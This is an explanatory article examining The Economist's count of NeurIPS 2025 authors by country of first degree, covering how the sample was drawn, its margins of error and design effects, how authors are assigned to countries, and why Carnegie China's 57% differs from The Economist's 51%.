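# The Economist's count of NeurIPS 2025 authors and China's share of AI talent

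## What The Economist counted and what it found

In March 2026 The Economist published *China is winning the AI talent race*, an article on where leading AI researchers study and work. Its main evidence came from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a yearly AI conference that publishes peer-reviewed papers. The Economist drew 600 papers at random from the December 2025 conference and traced the education of their almost 4,000 authors. Of these authors, 51% had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. The share with a first degree from an American university fell from roughly 20% to 12% over the same period.

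Nine of the ten universities where the most authors had studied as undergraduates were Chinese. Graduates of Chinese universities had also become much more likely to stay in China. In the 2025 sample, 68% of them were there, compared with about a third in 2019. The Economist cautioned that NeurIPS "may not be entirely representative of the field", because Chinese academics may have more to gain from a paper there and because America's best people increasingly work in secretive frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

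### NeurIPS and how a paper gets in

In most sciences, researchers publish finished work in a journal. In AI, they usually publish it at a conference, and the conference paper is the final publication. Speed is much of the reason. A conference has fixed dates for submissions and decisions, which were about four months apart for NeurIPS in 2025, and a journal can easily take longer. Researchers also have to choose where to publish, because NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* bars work already published in a journal or another conference's proceedings, or submitted there in parallel.

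AI has journals, some of them well regarded, that accept papers on a rolling schedule. NeurIPS now gives some of those papers a slot at the conference so that more people see them, and it lists 88 from three journals for this year's edition (NeurIPS, 2026). The main program of the 2025 conference had 5,290 papers of its own, so a conference is a sensible starting point for anyone who wants a long list of active AI researchers and their employers.

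NeurIPS began in 1987 and covers machine learning, neuroscience, statistics, computer vision and related fields. It drew 1,354 people in 2010. The NeurIPS fact sheet puts attendance at 13,000 in 2019 and registrations at about 26,400 in 2025, most of them for San Diego, with a small second site in Mexico City. The 2026 conference opens in Sydney on December 6, with satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026).

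For the 2025 edition, authors had to register an abstract by May 11. From that day nobody could join or leave the author list, which The Economist used for its count, though authors could change the order of the names even after acceptance. The full paper was due on May 15. Every co-author also needed an up-to-date profile, including a current employer or university, on OpenReview, the website that handles the reviewing.

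Reviewers then scored the papers and wrote comments. The review was double-blind, meaning that the papers carried no names and the authors didn't learn who had reviewed them. Authors had a week to respond. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighed the reviews and replies and recommended a decision. *Refining the Review Cycle*, a NeurIPS post about changes for 2026, tells area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program". Senior area chairs and the program chairs above them went over disputed cases, and authors heard the outcome on September 18. Those whose papers were accepted submitted final versions in October and presented the work in December.

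*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.52%. Five years earlier, NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions. The chairs describe the 2025 acceptance rate as on par with that of previous years, so the increase in submissions has made the program much larger.

Besides its main track, NeurIPS has two smaller ones with their own chairs and criteria. Datasets and Benchmarks, which began in 2021, is for datasets and the standard tests researchers use to compare models. It received 1,995 submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The Position Paper track, new in 2025, takes arguments about the field instead of technical results. NeurIPS later reported that the track's chairs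 gave full consideration to 496 papers and accepted 40.

Totals for NeurIPS 2025 differ between sources because of these tracks. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, starts from 5,823 accepted papers. That is 533 more than the main track's total, and roughly what the two small tracks would add if Datasets and Benchmarks accepted a quarter of its submissions, as it had in 2024. The Economist described its pool as more than 21,000 submissions with about a quarter accepted, which fits the main track.

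### MacroPolo's tracker

The Economist took its method and its 2019 figures from MacroPolo, a think tank that the Paulson Institute launched in June 2017 to explain China's economy to outsiders (Paulson Institute, 2017). In June 2020 MacroPolo released the Global AI Talent Tracker, a study of NeurIPS 2019 authors. The Paulson Institute's announcement, *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent*, names Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee as the study's authors.

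They reasoned that governments were arguing with very little data over who led in AI, and that researchers can at least be counted. The procedure is to take a random sample of accepted papers, list every author, and use sources such as LinkedIn and personal websites to find out where each took a first degree, where they did graduate work and where they are now.

MacroPolo chose to study papers at one conference rather than the most cited researchers. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* argues that citations are easier to distort. For instance, survey articles collect them easily, and groups of researchers can agree to cite one another. It also observes that studies based on citations tend to credit China with a substantially larger share of AI research, so MacroPolo did not pick NeurIPS as the measure most flattering to China.

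*America's Got AI Talent* (2020), MacroPolo's summary of the first edition of its tracker, concluded that the United States had a big lead and had built it on researchers from abroad. China was already the largest single source of NeurIPS authors in 2019, but most of them had left the country, and American institutions employed nearly 60% of all authors in the sample.

The second edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covered NeurIPS 2022 and put China's share at 47%. People often leave out this figure when they quote the rise from 29% to 51%, but it shows that 18 of the 22 percentage points had already come by 2022. Authors submitted their papers for that conference months before ChatGPT came out, so the boom that followed can't have caused most of the increase.

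MacroPolo closed in 2025, saying that the Paulson Institute would concentrate its research on supporting its own programs. The Economist then applied MacroPolo's method to NeurIPS 2025, and Carnegie China did the same with a much larger sample. The studies also overlap in people, since Sheehan, now at the Carnegie Endowment, contributed follow-up research on the 2019 authors to The Economist's article. Agreement between these studies is good evidence that the counting was done correctly, but much weaker evidence that the method measures the right thing, because they all use it.

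The number of American-trained authors at NeurIPS grew between 2019 and 2025, but their share fell because the number trained in China and elsewhere grew faster. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in its main track in 2025. If every paper had one author, a 20% American share in 2019 would be about 286 people, and a 12% share in 2025 would be about 635, more than twice as many. The Chinese-trained group would have grown from about 414 to about 2,698, or six and a half times as many. Real papers have several authors, and the samples suggest that the average has risen from about four to between six and seven, so the true growth in names on papers was larger for both countries.

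### What the headline's words mean

Most readers saw the finding described more loosely. The Economist wrote of researchers who "presented at NeurIPS 2025" and said that 51% of them "began their careers in China". City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported the figure as half of "all presenting researchers". Loose wording also appeared in China, where 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), an article on the news site ifeng.com, repeats the 29% and the 51% as the shares of authors who "started out" from China.

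Here, researchers are said to have begun their careers in China if they earned their undergraduate degree at a university there, regardless of where they first worked. A woman with an undergraduate degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing counts under China even if she then did her doctorate at Stanford, has worked for Google in California ever since and has become an American citizen. A classmate from her Beijing high school who went straight to Berkeley counts under the United States. Graduate students are also counted, though many would say they haven't begun their careers yet.

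MacroPolo used the undergraduate degree as a stand-in for where people come from, which is practical because researchers post their degrees online but seldom their nationality. In a Carnegie Endowment (2025) study that reuses the tracker's data, Sheehan and a co-author call it "a rough proxy for country of origin". The Economist is less careful in places. It introduces a figure on people with Chinese undergraduate degrees as evidence of how far America relies on "Chinese-born researchers". The two groups presumably overlap a great deal, but the data contain only the degree. "Chinese-trained" is the safer term, as long as it means only that someone's first degree is from a university in China and implies nothing about their nationality or later career.

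"Presented" is misleading in a different way, because it suggests people on a stage. NeurIPS 2025 had 87 talks and 5,290 posters, so most presenters stood next to a poster and answered questions. The Economist counted every name on the paper, whether or not that person attended. Most didn't have to. NeurIPS's *Author Registration* requires at least one author of each accepted paper to register for the conference in person, and someone with several papers needs only one registration. If none of the authors can travel, the NeurIPS poster instructions tell them to find someone else to present the work.

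Author lists suit this kind of count better than a survey of attendees, which would have reflected visas and travel budgets as well as research. The main site in 2025 was in the United States, and when the organizers chose which posters to show in Mexico City, they took into account that some authors might not get a visa. But counting names gives every author equal weight, so the fourth of seven authors adds as much to a country's total as the first.

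The article also claims that China now has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. The podcast version, The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*, leads with this claim, which readers can easily mistake for a result of the NeurIPS count. The comparison comes from Digital Science, a data firm, and covers far more people than the 51% figure, which describes those named on NeurIPS papers in a single year.

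## How the sample was drawn and how exact the percentages are

The 5,290 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025 list about 35,000 author names. MacroPolo considered tracing every author at a conference too slow and costly, so it used samples, and The Economist did the same.

### Drawing papers and tracing authors

Every accepted paper has the same chance of being drawn, and all of a drawn paper's authors are counted. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) explain in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that, for the 2019 conference, MacroPolo drew 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers and collected data on their 675 authors. For 2022, MacroPolo drew 186 papers, with 867 authors, from a pool of 2,671. (One table in its methodology misprints the pool as 2,761.) The Economist's sample of 600 papers and almost 4,000 authors is much bigger than either.

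According to *China is winning the AI talent race*, The Economist sampled and traced authors using "a mixture of AI and manual search". The AI presumably helped look people up, since picking papers at random takes only a random-number generator. The article doesn't explain how the work was split or how often a person checked the AI's findings.

MacroPolo gives two reasons for drawing papers rather than people: the sample then reflects the quality of the papers at the conference, and it supports estimates about papers as well as authors. Drawing papers also makes prolific authors more likely to be included. The Economist drew about 11% of the papers, so someone with one paper had an 11% chance of being in the sample, and someone with five had a 45% chance. The 51% is therefore closer to a share of the names on papers than to a share of the people behind them. The two shares would differ if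 Chinese-trained authors tended to have more or fewer papers each than other authors.

NeurIPS 2022 had 190 oral papers, the few accepted papers chosen for a talk. For this group only, MacroPolo looked up all 955 authors instead of taking a sample.

### Where the 7% comes from

MacroPolo puts the margin of error at 7% with 95% confidence. This means that if it drew a fresh sample many times over, about 95 in every 100 samples would give a percentage within 7 points of the true one. MacroPolo doesn't show the calculation, but the standard formula for a percentage reproduces it:

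margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Here p is the true share, n is the sample size and N is the pool size. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Because p is unknown before the study, planners use 0.5, as the textbook section *Sample Size Calculation for a Proportion* recommends. This is also the cautious choice, because it gives the widest margin.

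The second square root is the finite-population correction, which accounts for the smaller sampling error when a sample covers a sizable part of the pool. OpenStax's *Finite Population Correction Factor* advises using it when the sample exceeds 5% of the pool, as all three NeurIPS samples do.

For 2022, n is 186 papers and N is 2,671. The first part of the formula gives 7.2 points, and multiplying by the correction, 0.965, gives a margin of 6.9 points. The margin for 2019 is also 6.9 points. A margin of 7 points requires at least 173 papers for 2019 and 183 for 2022. MacroPolo drew 175 and 186, so it almost certainly chose its sample sizes to keep the margin within 7 points.

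The same rule gives The Economist's 600 papers a margin of 3.8 points. The margin is nearly the same whether the pool was the 5,290 main-track papers or the 5,823 in the Carnegie Endowment's study. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so The Economist needed more than three times as many papers to cut the margin by almost half.

But these calculations count papers, and the headline is about authors. If we use the 867 authors from 2022 instead of the 186 papers, the formula gives a margin of about 3 points instead of 7. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, and the more similar co-authors are, the closer it is to 7.

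### Why co-authors are not independent draws

Suppose a paper from a Tsinghua lab has seven authors. If the first three took their degrees in China, the other four probably did too. Looking them up adds some information to the sample, but less than looking up one author from each of four other papers would.

Survey statisticians know this problem well, because they often visit a few villages and interview many households in each. In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a handbook on household surveys, Kalton, Brick and Lê warn that the textbook formulas assume independent observations and often make such surveys look more exact than they are. The usual remedy is the design effect, a term Leslie Kish coined in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan, divided by the variance it would have if the same number of people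 had been drawn independently.

For samples drawn in clusters, such as papers, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of authors per paper and ρ (rho) measures how alike co-authors are. The derivation in Kish (1975), *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, is short. Score each author 1 if Chinese-trained and 0 if not, and let v be the variance of a single score. If the m scores on a paper were independent, their sum would have a variance of mv. If they are correlated, each author also forms a pair with each of the m − 1 others, which adds m(m − 1)ρv. Dividing the total by mv leaves 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

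The design effect would be 1 if co-authors were no more alike than strangers (ρ = 0), so each author would count as one independent observation. It would equal m if everyone on a paper always had the same background (ρ = 1), and The Economist's 4,000 authors would then provide only as much information as 600 independent ones, one for each paper. MacroPolo counts papers, which amounts to assuming that ρ is 1, so its 7% is a cautious figure.

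Neither MacroPolo nor The Economist has published a value for ρ, so this calculation assumes 0.4. In the 2025 sample, a co-author of someone Chinese-trained would then have a 71% chance of being Chinese-trained too, compared with 31% for a co-author of anyone else. With about 6.7 authors per paper, the design effect is 1 + 5.7 × 0.4, or about 3.3. Dividing 4,000 by this gives an "effective sample size", as Kalton and colleagues call it, of about 1,220 people. The margin for a share of 51% is then 2.8 points, or 2.6 after the finite-population correction.

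The Economist's other results allow a rough check of whether 0.4 is reasonable. It found that 68% of the Chinese-trained authors, or about 35% of all authors, were in China, and that 37% of all authors worked for Chinese organizations. So roughly 94 of every 100 authors at Chinese organizations were Chinese-trained, compared with about 26 of every 100 elsewhere. If every team worked either entirely in China or entirely outside it, this difference alone would make ρ about 0.43. Teams with members both inside and outside China would lower ρ, while labs abroad where most members come from China would raise it.

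The same check for 2019, with figures from Sheehan and Zhuang, gives about 0.28, because only 11% of authors worked for Chinese institutions. Assuming 0.4 may therefore make the 2019 margin too wide by less than half a point.

The table shows the margins for the Chinese-trained share, in percentage points, under three assumptions about co-authors. All of them include the finite-population correction.

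| Conference | Papers | Authors | Chinese-trained | Design effect at ρ = 0.4 | Margin if ρ = 0 | Margin if ρ = 0.4 | Margin if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 175 | 675 | 29% | 2.1 | ±3.2 | ±4.7 | ±6.3 |
| 2022 | 186 | 867 | 47% | 2.5 | ±3.2 | ±5.0 | ±6.9 |
| 2025 | 600 | almost 4,000 | 51% | 3.3 | ±1.5 | ±2.6 | ±3.8 |

The margins are about 5 percentage points either way for 2019 and 2022 and 3 points for 2025. The real margins are probably slightly wider, because the formula uses the average number of authors for every paper. Some papers have far more, and a single paper with 40 authors from one company would make up 1% of The Economist's sample.

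Clustering also makes this method inefficient. If The Economist had drawn about 1,220 names independently from the full list of authors, it would have had about the same precision with less than a third of the lookups, but it would have learned less about how teams are made up.

### Which changes are larger than chance

Both percentages in a comparison come from samples, so the margin of error for the difference between them has to allow for both. That margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins.

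From 2019 to 2025, the Chinese-trained share rose by 22 points, with a margin of about 5.4 points, so the true rise at the conference was very likely between 17 and 27 points. Even if co-authors were all alike, the range would widen only to between 15 and 29 points. Chance in the sampling can't explain a rise of this size. It also can't easily explain the fall in the American-trained share from roughly 20% to 12%, which has a margin of about 4.5 points at the same ρ.

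The share may well have risen after 2022, but these two samples can't establish it. The difference between 47% in 2022 and 51% in 2025 is 4 points, with a margin of error of 5.7, so the samples are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 10. Treating all the authors as independent would understate the margin, at 3.5 points, and make the increase look statistically significant.

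Margins of error are wider for smaller groups. *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, an early article by the think tank MacroPolo, estimated how many Chinese-trained authors NeurIPS had accepted over a decade, with a margin of 10% either way. The margin was 19% for those working outside China and 23% for those working in the United States.

The later studies also take some figures from a small part of the sample, so the size of the full sample can make those figures look more exact than they are. The Economist reports that the share of Chinese-trained authors who were in China rose from 58% in 2022 to 68% in 2025, but the 2022 figure is based on only about 400 people. With the design effects in the table, the margin of error for the difference is about 8 points, so the ten-point rise is only slightly outside it.

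### Errors that a larger sample does not cure

All these margins cover only sampling error, the chance variation in which papers were drawn. They assume that the researchers found every author and recorded the right degree, and mistakes of that kind don't shrink as the sample grows. MacroPolo reports zero margin of error for its figures on the 2022 oral papers, which is correct for sampling error because it covered every paper. But the figures could still be wrong if some of the 955 authors had no public CV.

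Some authors seem to be missing from the 2019 percentages. Sheehan and Zhuang report that exactly 100 people in the sample had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions, and that they made up 56% of all Chinese-trained authors. That implies about 179 Chinese-trained authors. Their reported share of the total is 29%, which implies a total of about 616, but the sample had 675 people. Similarly, 59% of authors were reported to be at American institutions and 27% of those to be Chinese-trained, which implies a total of about 628. Rounding can't account for the whole gap. Most likely, MacroPolo couldn't place about 50 or 60 people, or 7% to 9% of the sample, and left them out of the percentages.

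If none of the missing authors were Chinese-trained, the 2019 share would be about 27% instead of 29%. If all of them were, it would be about 35%. Suppose The Economist also failed to trace 9% of its authors, which is only a guess. The true share could then be anywhere from 46% to 55%, compared with the 51% it reported. That range is wider than the sampling margin, and drawing another 600 papers wouldn't narrow it. These are extreme cases, and even the worst combination of them leaves a rise from 35% to 46%, but a rise of only four points could easily disappear.

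The missing authors probably differ from the rest. A first-year doctoral student is less likely to have a website than a professor, and someone who has never looked for a job abroad has less reason to keep a LinkedIn profile in English. If such people are more often Chinese-trained, China's published shares are too low.

A hurried search can also attach one person's degree to another, because NeurIPS papers print names in Roman letters and many researchers share a name such as Wei Zhang or Yang Liu. These errors probably distort the ranking of universities more than the count by country, since the wrong Wei Zhang may well have studied in China too.

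Errors made at the same rate in both directions pull any share toward 50%. If researchers misclassified 5% of the Chinese-trained authors and 5% of everyone else, a true share of 51% would still come out at 51%, but a true share of 29% would come out at 31%. Such errors would make the rise since 2019 look slightly smaller than it was.

The change in tools is harder to allow for. The Economist used AI for part of its search, so it may have found people whom MacroPolo's staff would have given up on, or accepted matches they would have rejected. These differences could explain some of the rise or fall in the percentages between 2022 and 2025.

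Carnegie China's study of the same conference shows how large such differences can be. It covered 10,280 authors, according to 凤凰网, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that 57% of them were Chinese-trained, compared with 51% in The Economist's count. Carnegie China's sample wasn't random. It consisted of authors with full career histories, which researchers enter themselves on OpenReview (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1 point. The 6-point gap is too wide for sampling error, so it must come mostly from which authors the studies included and how they classified them.

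## How each author is assigned to a country

Many NeurIPS authors have lived in two or three countries, so a count by country depends on which one is used. MacroPolo's staff record the university and country of each author's first and highest degrees, the country where the author works, and the author's current institution and the country of its headquarters. They also note whether the author is still a graduate student and whether the institution is private or academic.

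### One author through the coding

Lin Yue, an invented researcher, earned her first degree at Tsinghua and her doctorate at Stanford, and now works in the American office of Tencent, a Chinese internet company. Coders would enter China for her first degree, the United States for both her highest degree and her current country, and China for her employer's headquarters.

Lin belongs to the 51% because of her first degree. Her job is harder to assign to a country because she works outside China for an institution headquartered there. The same problem arises for a classmate who lives in China and works at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, because Microsoft is an American company. Both cases depend on whether jobs are classified by location or by headquarters.

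The Economist seems to use both definitions. Its chart of Chinese-trained authors divides them into those working "inside China" and "outside China", which suggests it goes by where they work. The article also places 37% of all authors in Chinese "organisations" and 32% in American ones, which suggests it goes by where their employers are headquartered. If the wording is exact, the chart counts Lin as having left China, but the 37% for Chinese organisations also includes Lin.

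MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), an early study of NeurIPS 2018, used only the location of an institution's headquarters, so anyone at Microsoft's Beijing lab counted under the United States. The 100 Chinese-trained authors at American institutions whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed up in 2025 were also classified by headquarters. The Economist calls them "America-based", though some could have been in Beijing all along.

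### When an author fits two countries

AI researchers often have two jobs, typically a professorship and a post at a company. If a paper lists several affiliations for someone, MacroPolo uses the one that matches the email address on the paper. For their update, Sheehan and Zhuang instead used the affiliation under which the person published new research. If there were two, they checked the person's website to see which was the main one.

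The email rule is quick to apply, and two coders will nearly always get the same answer from it. But people choose an email address partly for convenience. A doctoral student at Peking University who writes a paper during an internship in Seattle could list either the university's address or the company's, and that choice would determine which country the student is assigned to.

For graduate school, MacroPolo uses the country of the highest degree that someone has earned or is working toward. A person with a master's degree from Tsinghua who is now a doctoral student at Stanford counts under the United States. Someone who took a master's degree at Stanford and then a doctorate at Tsinghua counts under China, so the data understate how many Chinese-trained authors have ever studied in America.

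MacroPolo counts Hong Kong as part of China and lists Taiwan separately. The Hong Kong rule probably makes little difference to figures on first degrees, but it matters more for figures on who stays, because a Peking University graduate who moves to Hong Kong for a doctorate is counted as staying in China. The Economist's ranking of countries by their number of top AI researchers has no entry for Hong Kong, which suggests that The Economist also counted it as part of China. The ranking has no entry for Taiwan either, so The Economist may have merged Taiwan with China or left it out.

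Kaiming He's career shows how these rules combine. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma, says He went from Tsinghua to a doctorate in Hong Kong and then to Microsoft's Beijing lab. There he co-wrote the most cited research paper of this century, by Nature's count. During his time at the lab, MacroPolo's rules would have assigned him to China by both degrees and by work location, but to the United States by his employer's headquarters.

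He is now a professor at MIT and a scientist at Google DeepMind. The email address on each paper would determine which institution gets the credit and whether he counts as an academic or a company researcher. His headquarters country is also uncertain, because Google DeepMind has its head office in London, its parent company is in California, and MacroPolo's rules don't cover subsidiaries.

Foreign campuses raise the same difficulty for first degrees. New York University awards undergraduate degrees at a campus in Shanghai. MacroPolo's 2019 study assigned institutions that operate in several countries to the country of their headquarters, which would count those graduates as American-trained. The tracker's published rules don't specify whether it kept this practice. Few NeurIPS authors can have such degrees, so the effect on the 51% must be tiny.

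### How well the first degree stands in for origin

The country of an AI researcher's first degree shows directly where they began their university training, but it is a proxy for where they come from.

MacroPolo used a slightly better proxy in its 2019 study. Its staff used the location of an author's high school when they could find it, and the location of the first degree when they couldn't. The tracker doesn't record high schools, probably because few researchers list them.

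Using the country of an author's first degree as a measure of origin misplaces two groups. Chinese nationals who went abroad at 18 count under the country where they studied, which makes China's share too low. Those who chose an American university also make America's share too high. Foreigners who took a first degree in China make China's share too high.

The first group is probably larger. MacroPolo also expected its method to slightly understate the Chinese share. It added that a second error might partly offset this one, because it had excluded some people at Chinese institutions who had Chinese surnames but whose first degrees it couldn't find. The errors can partly offset each other in estimates of where Chinese researchers work, since the first omits people who are mostly in America and the second omits people in China. But the second error lowers China's share of all authors further,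 because the people it omits are probably Chinese.

Neither group is likely to change China's share much. Suppose 5% of the authors with first degrees from outside China grew up in China, and 2% of the Chinese-trained authors grew up elsewhere. The first correction would add about 2.5 points to the 51% and the second would subtract about 1, so authors of Chinese origin would make up a little over 52%. These rates are guesses, but they would have to be several times higher to move the share by ten points.

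The American figure is less reliable, because American universities attract many foreign undergraduates and the American-trained group is only 12% of the authors. If a quarter of that group had come as international students, people who grew up in America and studied there would be 9% of the authors. The proxy therefore probably overstates how many NeurIPS authors grew up in America, perhaps by a large fraction.

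MacroPolo's early data offer a rough check on the Chinese share. For NeurIPS 2018, its staff counted 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames out of 3,824. They then researched 69 of them and estimated that 955 were Chinese-born, or 25% of all authors. A year later, the tracker put the Chinese-trained share at 29%. The years and methods differ, and the early study also often had to rely on first degrees, but it's mildly reassuring that a count that started from surnames produced a similar share.

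MacroPolo reports that 42% of the authors in 2022 were "foreign nationals currently working in a different country", but its data don't include nationality. It uses the country where an author studied as a proxy, so it would count an American who studied at Oxford and then took a job in Boston as a foreign national, but not a Chinese citizen with a Berkeley degree and a job at Google.

### How Carnegie China traced its authors

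Carnegie China used the OpenReview profiles that NeurIPS requires, which have room for a full career history, so it didn't have to search for each author's degrees. The Carnegie Endowment counts 25,677 authors on the 5,823 accepted papers. The study covers more than 10,000 of them, about 40%, all with a complete record from first degree to current employer. Stan reports that Ma and Yang processed the records with AI coding tools and that people checked the results.

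The figure of 25,677 almost certainly counts each person once, however many papers they had. The Economist's sample averages between six and seven authors per paper, so the 5,823 papers would have close to 39,000 names on them, or about 1.5 for each person. Carnegie China's percentages are therefore shares of people, while The Economist's are closer to shares of the names on papers.

Authors fill in their own profiles and know where they studied, so using profiles carries much less risk of giving one Wei Zhang the degree of another. It is also easy enough to do for thousands of people, which helps with small countries and individual universities. But authors choose how much of their past to enter. A professor may start the list with a doctorate or a first job, and the study leaves out anyone whose first degree is missing.

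### Why one study has 57% and the other 51%

The American-trained share is nearly the same in both studies, at 13% in Carnegie China's count and 12% in The Economist's. The one-point difference could easily be chance, but the six-point gap for China needs an explanation.

The Economist may have sampled only the main track, while Carnegie China's pool included another 533 papers, 9% of its total. If 51% of main-track authors were Chinese-trained, even a share of 100% in the smaller tracks would raise the overall figure only to about 55%, and a more realistic share of 60% would raise it by less than a point. The Economist may well have used the same papers, because its ranking of countries appears to count one lead author per paper, and the ranking's 2025 figures add up to 5,763, far more than the main track's 5,290 papers.

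Another possibility, inferred from the arithmetic, is that The Economist kept authors in its total even when it couldn't find their first degree. If it failed to trace a tenth of them, removing that tenth from the total would mean dividing every share by 0.9, which turns 51% into 56.7% and 12% into 13.3%. These round to Carnegie China's results of 57% and 13%.

There are reasons to doubt this striking match. The Economist's chart for 2019 divides first degrees into China (29%), the United States (20%) and "other" (51%), with no group for unknown degrees. The untraced authors are either in "other" or missing from the total. MacroPolo appears to have left them out, judging by its own numbers for that year, and The Economist says it followed MacroPolo's method. If The Economist also left them out here, there is no tenth to remove from the total.

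The workplace figures also point to another cause. The table applies the same correction to them.

| Share of authors | The Economist | The same, divided by 0.9 | Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 51% | 57% | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Work in China or for a Chinese organization | 37% | 41% | 41% |
| Work in the United States or for an American organization | 32% | 36% | 34% |

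Carnegie China's shares are also higher for workplaces, and for China the gap is about the same size. Missing degrees can't easily explain this, because NeurIPS papers print each author's affiliation, so The Economist should have known nearly everyone's workplace. It seems more likely that the two groups of authors differ. In Carnegie China's group, a smaller share trained outside both countries (30%, compared with 37%) and a smaller share work outside both (25%, compared with 31%).

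The requirement for a complete history could produce such a difference. If The Economist's shares are correct for all 25,677 authors, Carnegie China would get its results if complete profiles were available for 45% of the Chinese-trained authors, 43% of the American-trained and 32% of everyone else. These rates are quite plausible for an optional part of an online form. Age could be one reason the rates differ, since a doctoral student can enter a whole career in three lines. The Economist cites Digital Science's count that 47% of China's AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West.

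Counting people instead of names could also have widened the gap, if Chinese-trained authors have fewer papers each, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For that, authors trained outside both countries would need to average over a third more papers than Chinese-trained authors, and there is no obvious reason they would.

The most likely explanation is therefore that Carnegie China's group is not typical of the conference, though untraced authors in The Economist's total may also contribute to the difference. A random sample gives a better estimate of the overall Chinese-trained share, as long as the researchers traced nearly everyone in it. The Economist doesn't report how many authors it failed to trace, and knowing that number would help explain the difference more than adding another thousand profiles would.

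### Two baselines for 2022

The studies' figures for 2022 also differ. Sheehan and Zhuang cite MacroPolo's 2022 study as placing 42% of authors at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. (This 42% is separate from MacroPolo's 42% for people working abroad.) Carnegie China's comparison uses 46.4% for the United States and 27.1% for China, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The Chinese-trained share also differs slightly, at 46% instead of MacroPolo's 47%.

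Removing untraced authors could explain the difference only if the removal was uneven, with more of the missing people working in China or in third countries. An even removal would have raised both countries' workplace shares. If America's rose from 42% to 46%, China's would have risen from 28% to about 31%, but instead it is lower. An uneven removal could have happened if Carnegie China went back to the 2022 data and kept only complete histories.

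Counting researchers by their employer's headquarters instead of their location would explain the pattern more simply. American technology companies have research labs in London, Zurich, Toronto and Beijing, and all of those researchers would count toward the American share, including the ones in Beijing who would otherwise count toward China's. This would raise the American share by several points and lower the Chinese share a little, which matches the difference between the two baselines. However, the Carnegie Endowment describes its figures as shares "working in" each country, which suggests that it counted by location. Both explanations are inferences from the size and direction of the differences.

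The size of America's apparent decline depends on which study's 2022 figure is the baseline. Carnegie China puts the American share at 34.2% in 2025, about 12 points below its own 2022 figure but only 8 below MacroPolo's 42%. China's rise is about 13 points either way. The two studies may not measure the same thing, so taking both years from the same study is safer.

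## Where NeurIPS authors took their first degrees, by country and university

The figures on first degrees form two series. One combines MacroPolo's shares for 2019 and 2022 with The Economist's for 2025. The other is Carnegie China's comparison of 2022 with 2025. For smaller countries, China Banking News reports MacroPolo's 2019 shares, and Zhang (2025) gives MacroPolo's 2022 share for India. The 18% share for the United States in 2022 comes from The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*. Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper article, has the more exact Carnegie China figures.

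| First degree from | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2025, The Economist | 2022, Carnegie China | 2025, Carnegie China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29% | 47% | 51% | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| United States | 20% | 18% | 12% | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| All other countries | 51% | 35% | 37% | 33.9% | 29.3% |
| of which Europe without Britain | 18% | – | – | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| of which India | 8% | 5% | – | 6.2% | 4.0% |
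| of which South Korea | – | – | – | 4.8% | 5.7% |

In the first series, China's share grew by about 6 points a year up to 2022 and by just over 1 point a year afterward. In Carnegie China's series, it rose another 11 points after 2022, or nearly 4 a year. Sampling error could explain much of this difference, since the first series' samples are compatible with a rise of up to 10 points after 2022.

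Carnegie China also seems to have assembled a new group of authors for 2022. Herald Economy reports that Carnegie China's data for that year include 1,460 Chinese-trained researchers. If they make up 46.3% of the group, it contains about 3,150 people, far more than the 867 in MacroPolo's sample. If Carnegie China chose both groups by the same rule, any bias toward authors with complete profiles would largely cancel out in a comparison of the two years. The 11-point rise it found could then be about right even if its 57% is too high. China's share most likely kept growing after 2022, but more slowly than before.

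America's share hardly changed between 2019 and 2022, then fell by 6 points in one series and 6.5 in the other. Almost all of China's early gain was matched by a fall in the share of people trained in neither country, from 51% to 35% in three years. MacroPolo noted relative declines for India and Canada at the time, and its *Regional Dives* reports one for the Middle East. Over the whole period, China's share rose by 22 points, while America's fell by 8 and the rest of the world's by 14.

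Much of Europe's apparent fall from 18% to 7% is probably due to the two figures coming from different studies. Carnegie China's group seems to underrepresent authors trained outside China and the United States, and Europe's share fell by less than a percentage point within Carnegie's own series. MacroPolo also defines Europe inconsistently, listing Russia under Asia in its methodology but Russian universities under Europe on its regional page.

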